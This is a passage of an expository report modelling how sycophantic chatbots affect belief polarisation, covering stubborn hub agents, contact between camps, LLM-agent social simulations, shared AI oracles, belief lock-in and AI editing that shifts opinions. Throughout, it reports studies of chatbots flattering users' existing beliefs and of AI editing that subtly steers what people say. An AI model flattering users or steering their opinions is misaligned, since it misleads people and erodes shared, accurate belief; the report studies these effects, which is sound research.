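The definition of the budget matters at least as much. In a scale-free network with *γ* at 3, doubling *ω* takes four times as many teachers, because each new one is less well connected than the last. If an organiser pays for each teacher in proportion to their speed, ten teachers with a speed of 0.2 cost as much as forty with a speed of 0.05. In the worked case, the forty would need about 195 units of time and the ten would need 102, so it is better after all to concentrate the budget on fewer, faster teachers.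 Ghosh and colleagues offer no evidence on whether famous people charge in proportion to their audience, which would make it reasonable to count ties, or whether the main cost is training, which would make it reasonable to count teachers.

### Certainty without limit

By the tipping time in the worked case, the teachers give the false claim odds of about one to 460 million. Nobody holds a belief about vaccines or elections with that much confidence, and anyone who did would struggle to express it. The odds have to be this extreme because, in the model, a teacher's pull on a listener grows in proportion to the distance between their beliefs. Teachers have only a tenth of the ties, so their beliefs must be extremely far from the listener's to pull hard enough.

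If the teachers' belief instead stopped at 1%, they would need about 35% of the ties to tip this population, and a tenth would never be enough. If it stopped at 0.1%, they would need about 26%. In a scale-free network where every targeted hub agrees, those shares correspond to roughly 13% and 7% of the population, compared with 1% in the worked case. With such a limit, whether the teachers succeed depends on their share of ties, and speed affects only how soon they reach the limit. This supports spreading the effort more strongly than the budget rule does.

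Listeners in the model also never distrust a teacher for holding a view too far from their own. In many models of opinion dynamics, they do. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, for example, people average their opinions only with those close to their own. If people in the worked case ignored anyone more than 3 units of log-odds away, the teachers would lose their audience after about 5 units of time, having persuaded almost nobody.

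When people trust only those whose opinions are close to their own, speed can become a disadvantage. Khateri, Pourgholi and colleagues (2019) show that a stubborn minority can fully control opinions in a Hegselmann–Krause population by changing its own opinion slowly and deliberately. This strategy is nearly the opposite of using fast teachers, and it is uncomfortable to follow because informed people would have to understate what they know so that others keep listening.

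### The average and the gap

The tipping time concerns only the average belief, so it does not show what happens to two opposing camps. Solving the same equations for some simple cases gives mixed results.

Suppose that half of the population rests at 93% and half at 24%, that the two halves mix freely, and that there are no teachers. With the worked settings, conformity pulls the accurate half over the ridge, and the gap closes completely in a false consensus at 93%.

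The outcome is better if the camps share no ties with each other but a tenth of each camp's ties lead to teachers. The gap between the camps starts at 3.7 in log-odds, reaches about 3.8 halfway to the tipping time and is still about 3.5 just before it, then collapses when the mistaken camp tips. Researchers who stopped measuring at time 100 would conclude that the teachers had achieved almost nothing. The gap collapses only if both camps listen to the teachers. If only the accurate camp has ties to them, it becomes surer of the truth while the mistaken camp stays where it is, and the gap grows to about 4.3.

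Other models also suggest that membership of a camp can matter more than the number of ties. *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation* (2019) models a network containing two people who hold opposite views and never change their minds. A stubborn person at a hub is expected to win more followers than one at the edge, but one inside a close-knit community has a good chance of winning over that whole community. For a divided population, this suggests finding a trusted person in each camp before looking for the largest hub overall.

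An organiser who places well-informed people must choose how to judge the placement. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) considers placing stubborn agents to raise either the sum of everyone's opinions or the number of people whose opinions exceed a threshold. The organiser could improve either measure without changing the opinions of one camp at all.

### Whether hubs are the best place to start

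Ghosh and colleagues always place their teachers at hubs, so they compare more hubs with fewer. An older paper, *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012), makes the general case for hubs. It finds that, in models where people average their neighbours' views, positions with many ties seem to be good places for stubborn agents, since many others are then directly connected to one.

The case for targeting hubs is weaker when one informed contact is not enough to change someone's mind. People may pass on news after hearing it once, but give up a belief their friends share only after several of those friends have done so, a process called complex contagion. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, simulate it on artificial networks and on real ones, including friendships among American school students. When each person changes only after a certain share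 of their contacts have, influence tends to flow from the edges of the network towards the hubs. If the share is 10%, someone with 200 contacts needs about twenty of them to change first, while someone with ten contacts needs only one. People at the edges also tend to have friends who know each other and can reinforce the change.

*Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026) appears to find the opposite. In its simulations, contagions that begin with well-connected people are substantially more likely to spread through the whole network. The disagreement may arise partly because Tschofenig and Guilbeault divide a person's influence by their number of ties, so a hub can look weak per tie and still have a large total effect. They also find that the shift towards the edges does not occur when people change after a fixed number of their contacts do, regardless of how many contacts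 they have. In the school networks, the shift fades once people need about 20% of their contacts to change first, because little spreads at that point.

The teacher model has no such threshold, so one teacher moves a listener a little even if all of the listener's other friends disagree. It is an open question which assumption better fits beliefs that a chatbot has flattered. But the people in most need of correction have both a chatbot and like-minded friends supporting their view, so one person who disagrees seems likely to have little influence on them.

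Field trials support choosing messengers carefully, though not always choosing the person with the most ties. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, ran an experiment in 213 villages. Giving information to at least one person whom other villagers had nominated as good at spreading it increased its spread by more than 65%, compared with choosing people at random or by social status. Nobody had to map the network first, a large practical advantage over the teacher model, in which the organiser has to know how many ties each person has.

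*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes a public health trial in rural Honduras that compared targeting random people, the people with the most direct ties, and randomly chosen friends of random people. Targeting the friends worked best for one of the two behaviours studied, although that analysis relied on strong statistical assumptions. Both trials concerned useful information or health programmes, which few people had a reason to resist, so neither tested whether a hub can persuade people to give up existing beliefs.

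Online creators come closer to that. Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube between August and December 2024. According to Gizmodo, followers became more politically engaged and more favourable to progressive policies, and creators who mostly avoided politics had about three times as much influence on political beliefs as those known for politics. If creators' influence comes partly from not seeming political, recruiting them for an open campaign might weaken it.

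### Hubs who are wrong or paid

Hubs can spread a mistake as effectively as the truth, and the population in the worked example is far more vulnerable to the mistake. Suppose the population has settled at the accurate resting point, where average belief in the false claim is 24%. If the people who hold a tenth of the ties became fixed at only 70% belief in it, they would push everyone else past the tipping point, and the average would climb to more than 90%. Bringing the population back from there would take teachers who put the odds of the false claim being true at one to 460 million.

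The asymmetry arises because these settings make ordinary people lean towards the false claim. It would be smaller for a claim that people found less appealing, but nobody would need teachers for such a claim. An organiser who gives a few hubs more prominence should therefore consider how likely those hubs are to be wrong as well as how many people they reach.

A teacher who is wrong can also leave students undecided without persuading them. *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (2025) models a class of ten students judging how good an AI tool is, with a teacher who has the wrong answer and never changes it. Some students never settle on a view, because the teacher and a classmate who uses the tool influence them in different directions.

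Real populations also contain rival hubs. *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* (Glass and Glass, 2020) models two stubborn groups competing to influence everyone else under limited trust. A small change in the model's settings can move the whole population from one group to the other. The most successful group is often medium-sized and neither too extreme nor too central. A plan that relies on a few very certain teachers could therefore fail badly if the other side had its own teachers, a possibility that the model of Ghosh and colleagues leaves out.

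Hubs can also be bought. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, invented a consulting firm and offered 60 political influencers up to $2,000 each for a TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate, if they hid the payment. Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) reports that 21 were interested and raised no objection to the secrecy, while five declined. Those who were interested might not have posted the video, but their interest suggests that an organisation with money could recruit hubs about as easily as one with good evidence.

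Chatbot makers have their own interest in what people at the hubs say. Model Republic's November 2026 investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, usually without disclosing the payment. One post that disclosed its sponsor named a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These campaigns concerned policy, not sycophancy, but influencers who depend on such income would find it hard to warn their followers about a chatbot's flattery.

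## Changing who talks to whom

Informed people at hubs influence others through existing ties. Platforms could also change those ties by recommending accounts with opposing views, mixing unfamiliar posts into people's feeds, or bringing opponents into the same discussion. Someone who regularly hears from people who disagree can learn their reasons, and those people can contradict the chatbot.

Most of the models that test this idea describe people who influence only one another, with no sycophantic chatbot. Their results therefore carry over only if contact between people is strong enough to outweigh a chatbot that agrees with each user in private.

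### Averaging, with less weight on distant views

The simplest models of contact use averaging, as the DeGroot model does. But people tend to take views close to their own more seriously. Alvim, Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Model for Polarization Under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, add this tendency. Each person has a belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). In every round, person *i* works out the following amount for each contact *j*, averages the amounts (counting a zero for themselves) and adds the result to their own belief:

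influence of *j* on *i* × (1 − distance) × (*j*'s belief − *i*'s belief)

The distance is the gap between the two beliefs. Without the middle factor, this is ordinary averaging. The factor makes a contact's pull grow with distance up to a gap of 0.5 and then weaken, so someone 0.8 away pulls no harder than someone 0.2 away. If two people start at 95% and 5%, each with an influence of 0.5 on the other, they come within 10 percentage points after four rounds of plain averaging, but after nine with the bias.

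The bias delays agreement without preventing it. Alvim and colleagues prove that everyone's beliefs converge on a single value whenever influence can pass from everyone to everyone, directly or through a chain of other people. The one exception is a population in which every person starts at exactly 0 or exactly 1, where nobody ever moves. They also prove that if polarisation never disappears, at least one of four conditions must hold:

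- Influence is unbalanced, meaning that somebody influences others more, or less, than others influence them.
- The population contains groups with no ties between them.
- Everyone starts at exactly 0 or 1.
- All beliefs approach a value on the border between two of the categories in the polarisation measure. People who approach 50% from opposite sides, for example, may still make opposite decisions about a vaccination.

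A platform could affect the first two. Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with a model of six people who disagree about whether vaccines are safe. In one version, influence can reach everyone, and polarisation disappears after about 20 rounds. When they make every influence mutual, it disappears after about 8. When they instead reverse two of the original influences, so that two people affect others but listen to nobody, polarisation falls but stays above zero permanently.

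The same example shows that ties also determine what people end up agreeing on. The six people's average confidence that vaccines are safe starts at 47%. In the first version they settle between 20% and 40%, and in the mutual version they settle higher. If influence is mutual and everyone has the same number of contacts, the final belief is the average of the starting ones. Contact then brings people's beliefs together without moving the average closer to the truth, as in the two-person example.

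Contact can also appear to fail at first. In a simulation of 1,000 people in two groups, with strong ties inside each group and weak ones between them, polarisation first rose as each group quickly came to agree internally, then fell as the weak ties closed the gap between the groups. A platform might abandon a change to its recommendations that was working if it judged the results after a few weeks.

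### A minority that rejects unwelcome facts

*When facts fail* (Sikder, Smith and colleagues, 2020) models people who exchange pieces of evidence instead of opinions. Everyone starts with one piece, called a signal, which is more likely than not to point towards the truth. In each round, people share all the signals they hold with their *k* contacts, and each person sides with the answer that more of their signals support. They count repeated signals as new ones.

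Most people accept every signal they receive, but a fraction *f* of the population is biased. When a signal contradicts a biased person's current side, they reject it with probability *q*, replace it with a supporting signal and pass that on. They can still change sides if enough contrary evidence gets through, and they then start rejecting signals that support their former side.

Without biased people, everyone ends up with the original mix of signals. If some people are biased, the outcome depends entirely on which sides they settle on. If *q* is above one half, they keep the side they started on, and the average mix among everyone else comes to match the share of biased people on each side. Suppose 1,100 people receive signals that are right 60% of the time. If they all pooled their signals honestly, the majority would almost certainly be right. If 11 of them are biased, the average mix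 depends on those 11 people's first signals and favours the wrong side about one time in four.

More ties reduce the differences between unbiased people. If *x* is their average share of correct signals, the variance between them is approximately

*f* × *q*² × *x*(1 − *x*) / *k*

Doubling everyone's ties therefore offsets a doubling in the share of people who are biased, which Sikder and colleagues call the trade-off between bias and connectivity. Whether people benefit depends on which side most of the biased minority is on. The table shows the formula's results for a population in which a fifth of people are biased and reject every unwelcome signal.

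| Ties per person | Unbiased people who are right, if 60% of the biased are right | If 40% of the biased are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 15% |
| 10 | 93% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

Polarisation falls by the same amount in both columns. In the second, it falls because nearly everyone comes to believe the false claim.

A related danger of milder bias is that the larger camp can convert the smaller one. When *q* is 0.2, both camps survive only if between 37.5% and 62.5% of the biased people start on the correct side. Outside that range, each convert adds to the pressure on the rest of the smaller camp, and that camp's signals almost vanish. An intervention that made people less stubborn could therefore turn a divided population into a unanimous one, holding whichever answer most of the biased people started with.

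Sikder and colleagues checked the trade-off against survey data from US counties. They used how often people discussed global warming as a measure of ties, and broadband access as a measure of how easily people could find news that suited their views. More people accepted that the planet is warming in counties where they discussed it more. Broadband access was also associated with greater acceptance, but the association turned negative once the researchers controlled for discussion. This pattern fits the model. However, people who accept global warming may also be more willing to talk about it, a problem the researchers tried to correct for statistically. Broadband also gives people access to much more than biased news.

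The paper also mentions downsides to debunking, and its equations suggest two. A biased person who receives a correction may replace it with a new signal for the false claim and pass that on. A correction given once to unbiased people does no harm, but its effect eventually disappears because only the biased people's preferred sources determine the long-run mix.

The first worry is probably overstated. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs described earlier, evidence usually moved people in the direction it pointed. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, and in ordinary life corrections often don't reach the people they are meant for. *Debunking in a world of tribes* found that debunking posts on American Facebook circulated mainly among people who already followed science pages, and that few followers of conspiracy pages engaged with them. The American Psychological Association's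 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, adds that people inclined to believe a false claim avoid its correction. These findings strengthen the case for ties between the camps, because a correction from a friend is harder to avoid than a post on a page one never visits.

### Distrust, and agreement that comes too early

Connecting people does not help if they disbelieve what they hear from each other. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models a community choosing between two options, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that option A works half the time, but nobody knows whether option B works slightly more or slightly less often than that. People use whichever option they think is better and report their results honestly.

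*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) reports simulations of a community whose members share their results. When everybody saw everybody else's results and trusted them all equally, they always ended up agreeing. O'Connor and Weatherall then had members treat a colleague's results as less certain the further that colleague's beliefs were from their own. With this change, the community could split into stable camps, and its beliefs were typically less accurate.

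The split lasts because people who prefer A stop trying B and so produce no evidence about it. Only people who prefer B can provide that evidence, and the first group discounts their results. Once the two groups' beliefs are so far apart that the first group disregards those results completely, it can no longer correct its view.

The researchers' example is Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. A minority of doctors believe that it can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. Both camps want to relieve patients' suffering and read the same articles, but the majority regards the minority as quacks, and the minority suspects the majority of serving industry.

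This seems to contradict the theorem of Alvim and colleagues, in which people also discount those who disagree. But in their model, a contact with distant views keeps some weight unless the two people hold exactly opposite certainties, so enough rounds of contact always end the polarisation. Where people can discount each other entirely, extra ties between them don't change their beliefs. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) notes that distrust can cause polarisation in a network of any structure, and that different causes of lasting disagreement call for almost completely different interventions. A platform would therefore need to know whether its users don't hear each other or don't believe what they hear.

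Contact can also do harm when people trust each other completely. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman simulated the same kind of choice without any distrust. He found that in some settings a community was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results. He also found that communities that were faster when they did reach the correct answer were generally less likely to reach it.

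Suppose, for example, that ten people barely favour option B, which works 51% of the time, and each tries it ten times. Their 100 results will include fewer than 50 successes about 38% of the time. If everyone sees all the results, all ten may then switch to A and, because nobody tries B again, never find out that they were wrong. If each person sees only their own results and those of two neighbours, some of them will usually see encouraging results and keep testing B.

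Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2015) found that this benefit of ignorance did not hold up across changes in the model's settings, and they question how far such models can guide real communities. Zollman (*Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, 2012) argues that more contact can help people reach both agreement and the truth, but not always, so policies to increase it do not deserve unqualified support. The benefit of ignorance is a weak reason to keep people apart, but it does show that quick agreement is poor evidence that contact has worked.

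### What a private chatbot changes

In the models discussed so far, no steady force pushes apart two people who listen to each other. A sycophantic chatbot adds one by reinforcing its user's beliefs, regardless of whom that user talks to. Contact between people then has to outweigh this reinforcement as well as overcome their original disagreement.

This becomes harder when the discount of Alvim and colleagues is added to the two-person example from the first section. In that example, with a chatbot reinforcement of 0.10 a round, contact strength had to exceed 0.05 to stop the gap from growing, however far apart the two people were. Suppose they now discount each other in proportion to the distance between their beliefs in percentage points, and no outside evidence reaches them.

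| Beliefs of the two people | Contact needed without the discount | Contact needed with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 73% and 27% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 88% and 12% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Each round of flattery raises the amount of contact needed in the next round to keep the pair from polarising. The theorem about inevitable agreement therefore no longer applies, and timing matters because a level of contact that would have been enough at the start is far too weak a few dozen rounds later.

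The model of Sikder and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. They show that a biased person behaves like someone with a private source that always supports their current view. They had selective news reading and personalised feeds in mind, but the description fits a sycophantic chatbot well. If everyone uses one, the whole population is biased, and *q* is the share of unwelcome evidence that the chatbot's replies displace.

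People then change their minds only if the share of opposing signals among their contacts exceeds 1/(2(1 − *q*)). This threshold is 50% without a chatbot, 63% when *q* is 0.2 and 83% when it is 0.4. When *q* is 0.5 or higher, people don't change their minds even if all their contacts disagree with them.

The trade-off between bias and connectivity also disappears. It existed because ties brought varied evidence to people who had no private source. When everyone has one, the average difference between the two camps' signal mixes in the equations is exactly *q*, regardless of the number of ties. If two equally large camps mix at random and *q* is 0.2, signals for the claim make up 60% of one camp's evidence and 40% of the other's, whether each person has five contacts or fifty. More contacts only make people within each camp more alike. This calculation assumes that friends' evidence and the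 chatbot's replies compete for the same space in a person's mind, which may overstate how much of the friends' evidence a chatbot displaces. But it suggests that reducing sycophancy and increasing contact are poor substitutes for each other, since extra ties cannot make up for a chatbot that stays as flattering as before.

*Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) models approval directly. People in the model voice one of two opinions, and they become more attached to it when a contact agrees and less attached when a contact disagrees. Opposing camps can form and persist even in a connected network if its communities are separate enough. Nobody in the model distrusts or avoids opponents. People at the edge of a community hear disagreement, but they hear more approval from their own side.

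In this model, a sycophantic chatbot would be a contact that never disapproves. Its effect should depend on whether the user ever voices the opposite opinion. A user who voices only one view gets approval for that view alone. If the user sometimes argues the other side, the chatbot would approve of both views equally, so its approval would cancel out and other people's reactions would determine the user's opinion.

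### Simulations with language-model agents

Equations leave out what people say to each other, so some researchers simulate populations in which a language model plays each person. The model writes posts in that person's character and reports how the person's opinion changes after reading others' posts.

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier simulation of this kind by Wang and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini played all the agents, who were connected in a network with a few large hubs. The researchers varied only whose opinions the agents saw, and ran each version five times. They measured polarisation as the variance of beliefs, which started at about 2.13.

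| Opinions the agents saw | Final polarisation | Change from the start | Correlation between agents and their neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 2.72 | +0.59 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.43 | +0.30 | 0.45 |
| Opposing | 1.80 | −0.34 | 0.41 |

Removing the filter that selected like-minded opinions halved the rise in polarisation. Only deliberate exposure to opponents brought polarisation below its starting level. Even then, agents still resembled their neighbours as much as before, so local clusters remained.

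Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, tested several changes to who talks to whom in a more hostile setting. They used real networks from Twitter and Reddit and, in the standard attack, turned six users into manipulators with fixed, extreme opinions. Each manipulator pushed further in the direction they had already leaned, so the attack is somewhat like sycophancy, except that it comes from six public accounts instead of a private source for each person.

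The defences included adding random ties between unconnected users, showing people randomly chosen earlier posts, inserting neutral content, hiding half of the posts by users with strong opinions, and encouraging quieter users to post more. All reduced polarisation under attack, but in general none brought it back to the level without manipulators. Encouraging quieter users had a notable effect because it stopped the manipulators from dominating the conversation. That advantage would be smaller against chatbots, because other people's posts take up none of a user's time in a private chat.

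The researchers also appointed moderators. Some always posted neutral content, while others, called contrarians, opposed the prevailing view around them. Contrarians generally worked better than neutral moderators when the network was under attack and highly polarised. Without an attack, contrarians could increase polarisation because they exposed moderate users to extreme opinions.

With artificial agents, researchers can find out which part of a simulated society produces a result by changing one part and rerunning the simulation. Simulations are much weaker evidence about how strongly people would react, because results depend on how the agents are designed and nobody knows which design is closest to a human being. In a version of the EASE simulation with posts and replies, removing the agents' memory of their own past decisions lowered final polarisation from 2.99 to 2.70, about as much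 as switching from like-minded to random exposure had lowered it in the original version. When Sarangi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small Qwen model, agents no longer came to resemble their neighbours at all.

Language models are also trained on many texts about echo chambers, so an agent may reproduce what those texts describe instead of responding to its situation. A model that tends to agree with whoever is talking may also change its stated view after an opposing post more easily than a person would, which would make contact with opposing views look more effective than it is. Sarangi and colleagues warn that such findings must be compared with real data before they can support strong claims about people.

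### People who could choose their groups

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment with 711 Americans in 80 online sessions on contested political topics. Each session had four rounds. In each round, people discussed a topic in groups of three or four for three minutes and could then stay, join another group or start a new one.

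In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of three conditions. In the first, participants wrote without help. In the second, participants saw messages suggested by GPT-4o, which based them only on the participant's own opinion and was instructed to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)". In the third, the suggestions also took account of the other group members' opinions, acknowledged their points and looked for common ground. The second condition resembles sycophancy more closely than anything in the contact models, although the AI wrote on the user's behalf instead of replying to them.

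The main measure was segregation, the correlation (from −1 to 1) between the opinions of people in the same group. It fell by 0.135 when the AI's suggestions took account of others, and the trend differed clearly from that without AI. Suggestions that reinforced the user's own stance had no detectable effect on segregation, but with them the average opinions of different groups moved apart almost three times as fast as without AI.

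Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated opinion during the session, so the suggestions worked mainly by changing who stayed with whom. Without AI, messages became less positive as differences within a group grew. With suggestions that took account of others, this decline almost disappeared, and groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more diverse afterwards. The researchers did not manipulate tone separately, so the explanation based on tone is less certain than the effect on segregation.

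In a fourth condition, participants saw a permanent instruction to acknowledge others' points and find common ground, and wrote every message themselves. Their messages became slightly more positive, but segregation did not change. The researchers ran this condition in May 2026, at least nine months after the others, so differences between the two sets of participants could explain part of the difference in results.

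This is encouraging for a population with sycophantic chatbots, because it suggests that an AI can help people stay in contact with those who disagree with them, which is the necessary first step in the models. But it does not show that staying in contact changes their beliefs, and half an hour among strangers is a poor guide to families or workplaces, where people cannot easily switch groups.

### The price of more contact

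People have reasons for choosing whom they follow, and a platform that fills their feeds with opponents overrides that choice. Some people will undo the change by unfollowing the new accounts. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the participants changed groups after each round. The network in Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' simulations is fixed, so added ties last for the whole run. The simulations therefore overstate the benefit of ties that people would drop within a week.

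Suggested messages leave people free to choose their contacts, but they affect what people say. Participants sent 96% of the suggestions they used without editing them. Huq and colleagues warn that automated politeness could oversimplify disagreements or favour one group's idea of civility, and that people may trust a conversation less if they suspect that an AI wrote half of it. The system also has to collect or infer the views of everyone in the group, which raises problems of privacy and consent. People may also like suggestions that take account of others less. Participants used AI suggestions for 37% of their messages when the suggestions did this, compared with 45% when they simply reinforced the user's stance.

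Contact can also expose people to abuse. Huq and colleagues point out that less segregation does not help someone who is being harassed or has much less power than the people they are talking to. They also cite a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased political polarisation. Banisch and Olbrich, however, cite a 2016 experiment that found no sign of people moving away from views very different from their own. Backlash may therefore depend on how people encounter opposing views, and reading a stream of posts from strangers is probably one of the worse ways.

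Changing who talks to whom can also suppress ideas that turn out to be right, and this harm is the hardest to notice. In Sikder and colleagues' model, accuracy is highest when some people are biased, because two stubborn groups keep both kinds of evidence in circulation. The share of biased people that maximises accuracy rises with the number of social ties. Zollman's results also suggest that lasting disagreement can improve accuracy where evidence is scarce and early luck matters. Neither finding applies well to settled questions such as vaccine safety, where keeping the false view alive would lead to few new discoveries.

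For open questions, one compromise is to let groups gather evidence separately and bring them together later. But if each member talks to a sycophantic chatbot in the meantime, the groups' views may be so far apart when they meet that neither group believes what the other has found.

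## One shared model or many tailored ones

One way to give a divided population something in common is for everyone to consult the same chatbot. If a supporter and an opponent of a vaccine mandate ask it about side effects and get the same answer, they at least start from the same facts. Dan Williams, as summarised by the news site Hvylya, adds that competition pushes such a model towards accuracy, because AI companies serve people of every political persuasion and would lose them by giving unreliable answers. Some results for Grok, the chatbot built into X, fit this view. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a comparison in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers' verdicts matched each other (59.3%).

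The opposing worry is that a shared source can mislead everyone at once, leaving nobody who heard something different to point out the error. Both views can be true of the same model.

### An oracle that everyone consults

In the Hegselmann–Krause model, opinions run from 0 to 1, and each person repeatedly moves to the average of all opinions within a fixed limit of their own. A large limit tends to produce a single shared opinion, and a small one produces camps that no longer influence each other. If the limit is 0.08, two camps at 0.2 and 0.8 will never move.

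Allen G. Rodrigo adds an oracle, an AI that has no knowledge of its own and reports the average opinion of the community. A person who consults it moves to

*β* × (oracle's report) + (1 − *β*) × (average of nearby opinions),

where *β* is the weight they give the oracle. Rodrigo simulated communities of 500 people with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1. When everyone took the oracle into account, however far it was from their own view, all opinions converged, even with *β* as low as 0.01. The two camps in the example show why. The oracle reports 0.5, so each round shrinks the gap between them by 1%. After about 200 rounds the camps are within 0.08 of each other, and they merge.

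When people heeded the oracle only if its report was close to their own opinion, camps often persisted, much as they did without an oracle. Both camps in the example would ignore a report of 0.5 because it is 0.3 away from their opinions. If a sycophantic oracle told each person only what that person already thought, everyone would listen to it, but the camps would stay where they were.

In further simulations, some people also had direct evidence of the true value, which Rodrigo set at 0.8. When everyone had this evidence, they all reached the truth with or without the oracle, but giving the oracle a lot of weight slowed them down. With a weight of 0.32 on the oracle and 0.01 on the evidence, people first gathered around the average opinion and then moved slowly towards 0.8. By a calculation made for this report, that second phase went at about half the speed it would have without the oracle.

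When only 5% of people had evidence, the oracle could help. Without it, informed people who gave their evidence a lot of weight moved to 0.8 so quickly that they stopped influencing the others. When everyone gave the oracle enough weight, the whole community followed the informed people. Training the oracle only on informed people's opinions made its reports accurate, but hardly changed how close the community ended up to the truth.

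A committed 5% who held a false value would move everyone else's beliefs toward it in the same way, because nothing in the equation marks 0.8 as correct.

### How a population can lock in an error

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI that learns from people who are learning from it. One AI and *N* − 1 users all estimate the same unknown quantity over repeated rounds.

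1. Everyone takes a new measurement with some random error and combines it with their own earlier ones.
2. The AI reads every user's current belief and adds it to its own evidence, with a weight of *λ*₁ per user.
3. The AI announces the result, and each user adds it to their own evidence with a weight of *λ*₂.

The users and the AI all treat what they hear as independent evidence, even though the AI's announcement already contains the users' beliefs, and those beliefs already contain its earlier announcements. If the AI obtains one unit of evidence from outside, it passes *λ*₂ units to each user. When it next reads all the users, it gets back an echo of (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ units, which it treats as new evidence. If that number is 0.5, each echo is half the size of the last, and the original unit ends up counting as two. If it is above 1, each echo is larger than the last, and early evidence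 eventually outweighs everything that arrives later.

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief converges on the truth when (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is at most 1, and that the probability of converging on the truth is zero when it is above 1. In their simulations, every run reached the truth at a value of 0.9 and a false belief at 1.1. At exactly 1, beliefs still moved towards the truth, but people became too confident on the way.

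With 100 users, the condition holds once both weights exceed 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the weight on each individual usually falls as the population grows, which makes the condition harder to meet than this example suggests. If an AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the product would equal *λ*₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI's evidence more than their own.

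In this theorem, a "false belief" is any value other than exactly the right one. Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.2, which puts the product at 4, far above the threshold. By a calculation made for this text, the population typically locks in an error less than a tenth as large as the error in one person's single measurement, because the early errors of 100 people mostly cancel out. The greater danger is early evidence that misleads everyone in the same direction, as a rumour can. In this example, all the evidence that arrives after the tenth round together carries about 0.1% of the final weight, so a later correction would barely change what people believe.

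Qiu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that such loops exist. In the first, 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, that summarised their own beliefs back to them. Opinions grew much more alike and settled near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the agents' average opinion moved from close to 0.5 to about 0.9. Averaging alone cannot cause that shift, so the language model itself must have pushed opinions in that direction. The result may therefore reflect GPT-4.1-Nano more than feedback between people and AI.

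The second kind comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. The researchers measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety bent downwards after each of three model updates. But over the whole year, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures showed a loss of variety after updates, two of them statistically significant. This is weak evidence of lock-in, because people who write about fewer subjects have not necessarily come to agree about them.

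If the feedback loop is the problem, companies could slow it down by retraining their models more slowly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* models an AI that retrains on the beliefs of two groups whose members talk mostly among themselves. The AI's designers do not know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. When retraining is fast, practically no way of weighting the two groups in the training data improves learning in every plausible case. When retraining is slow enough, a range of weightings does, because the AI draws more on a longer history of beliefs and less on its own recent influence.

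### A small leaning that spreads

A shared model can also have a leaning that its users did not give it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports an experiment in which nine language models were told to improve human-written social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions the posts expressed. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to every topic tested except atheism.

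The researchers then modelled a network in which an AI edits what people tell each other. Each person's opinion is a mix of their original view, with weight *w*, and the edited opinions of their contacts, with weight 1 − *w*. Editing keeps a share *m* of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's own neutral point. The AI therefore acts like an extra contact whom everybody has and who never changes their mind. If people are equally stubborn and influence each other in a balanced way, then

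lasting shift in average opinion = (1 − *w*) / [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *m*)] × the shift from a single edit.

Suppose that *w* is 0.3, *m* is 0.9 and the AI's neutral point is 0.8. Two equally large camps start at 0.25 and 0.75 and have no contact with each other. A single round of editing would raise the average opinion by 3 percentage points, but the lasting increase is 5.7 points. The gap between the camps shrinks from 50 points to about 41, only because the AI's leaning pulls both towards the same point.

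In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom let the AI edit their posts, the lasting shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the shift from a single edit. That is the most extreme case, and the model assumes the AI edits everything its users post. If the original bias is tiny, nine times that bias may still be small. Even so, testing a model one reply at a time could greatly understate its effect on a population.

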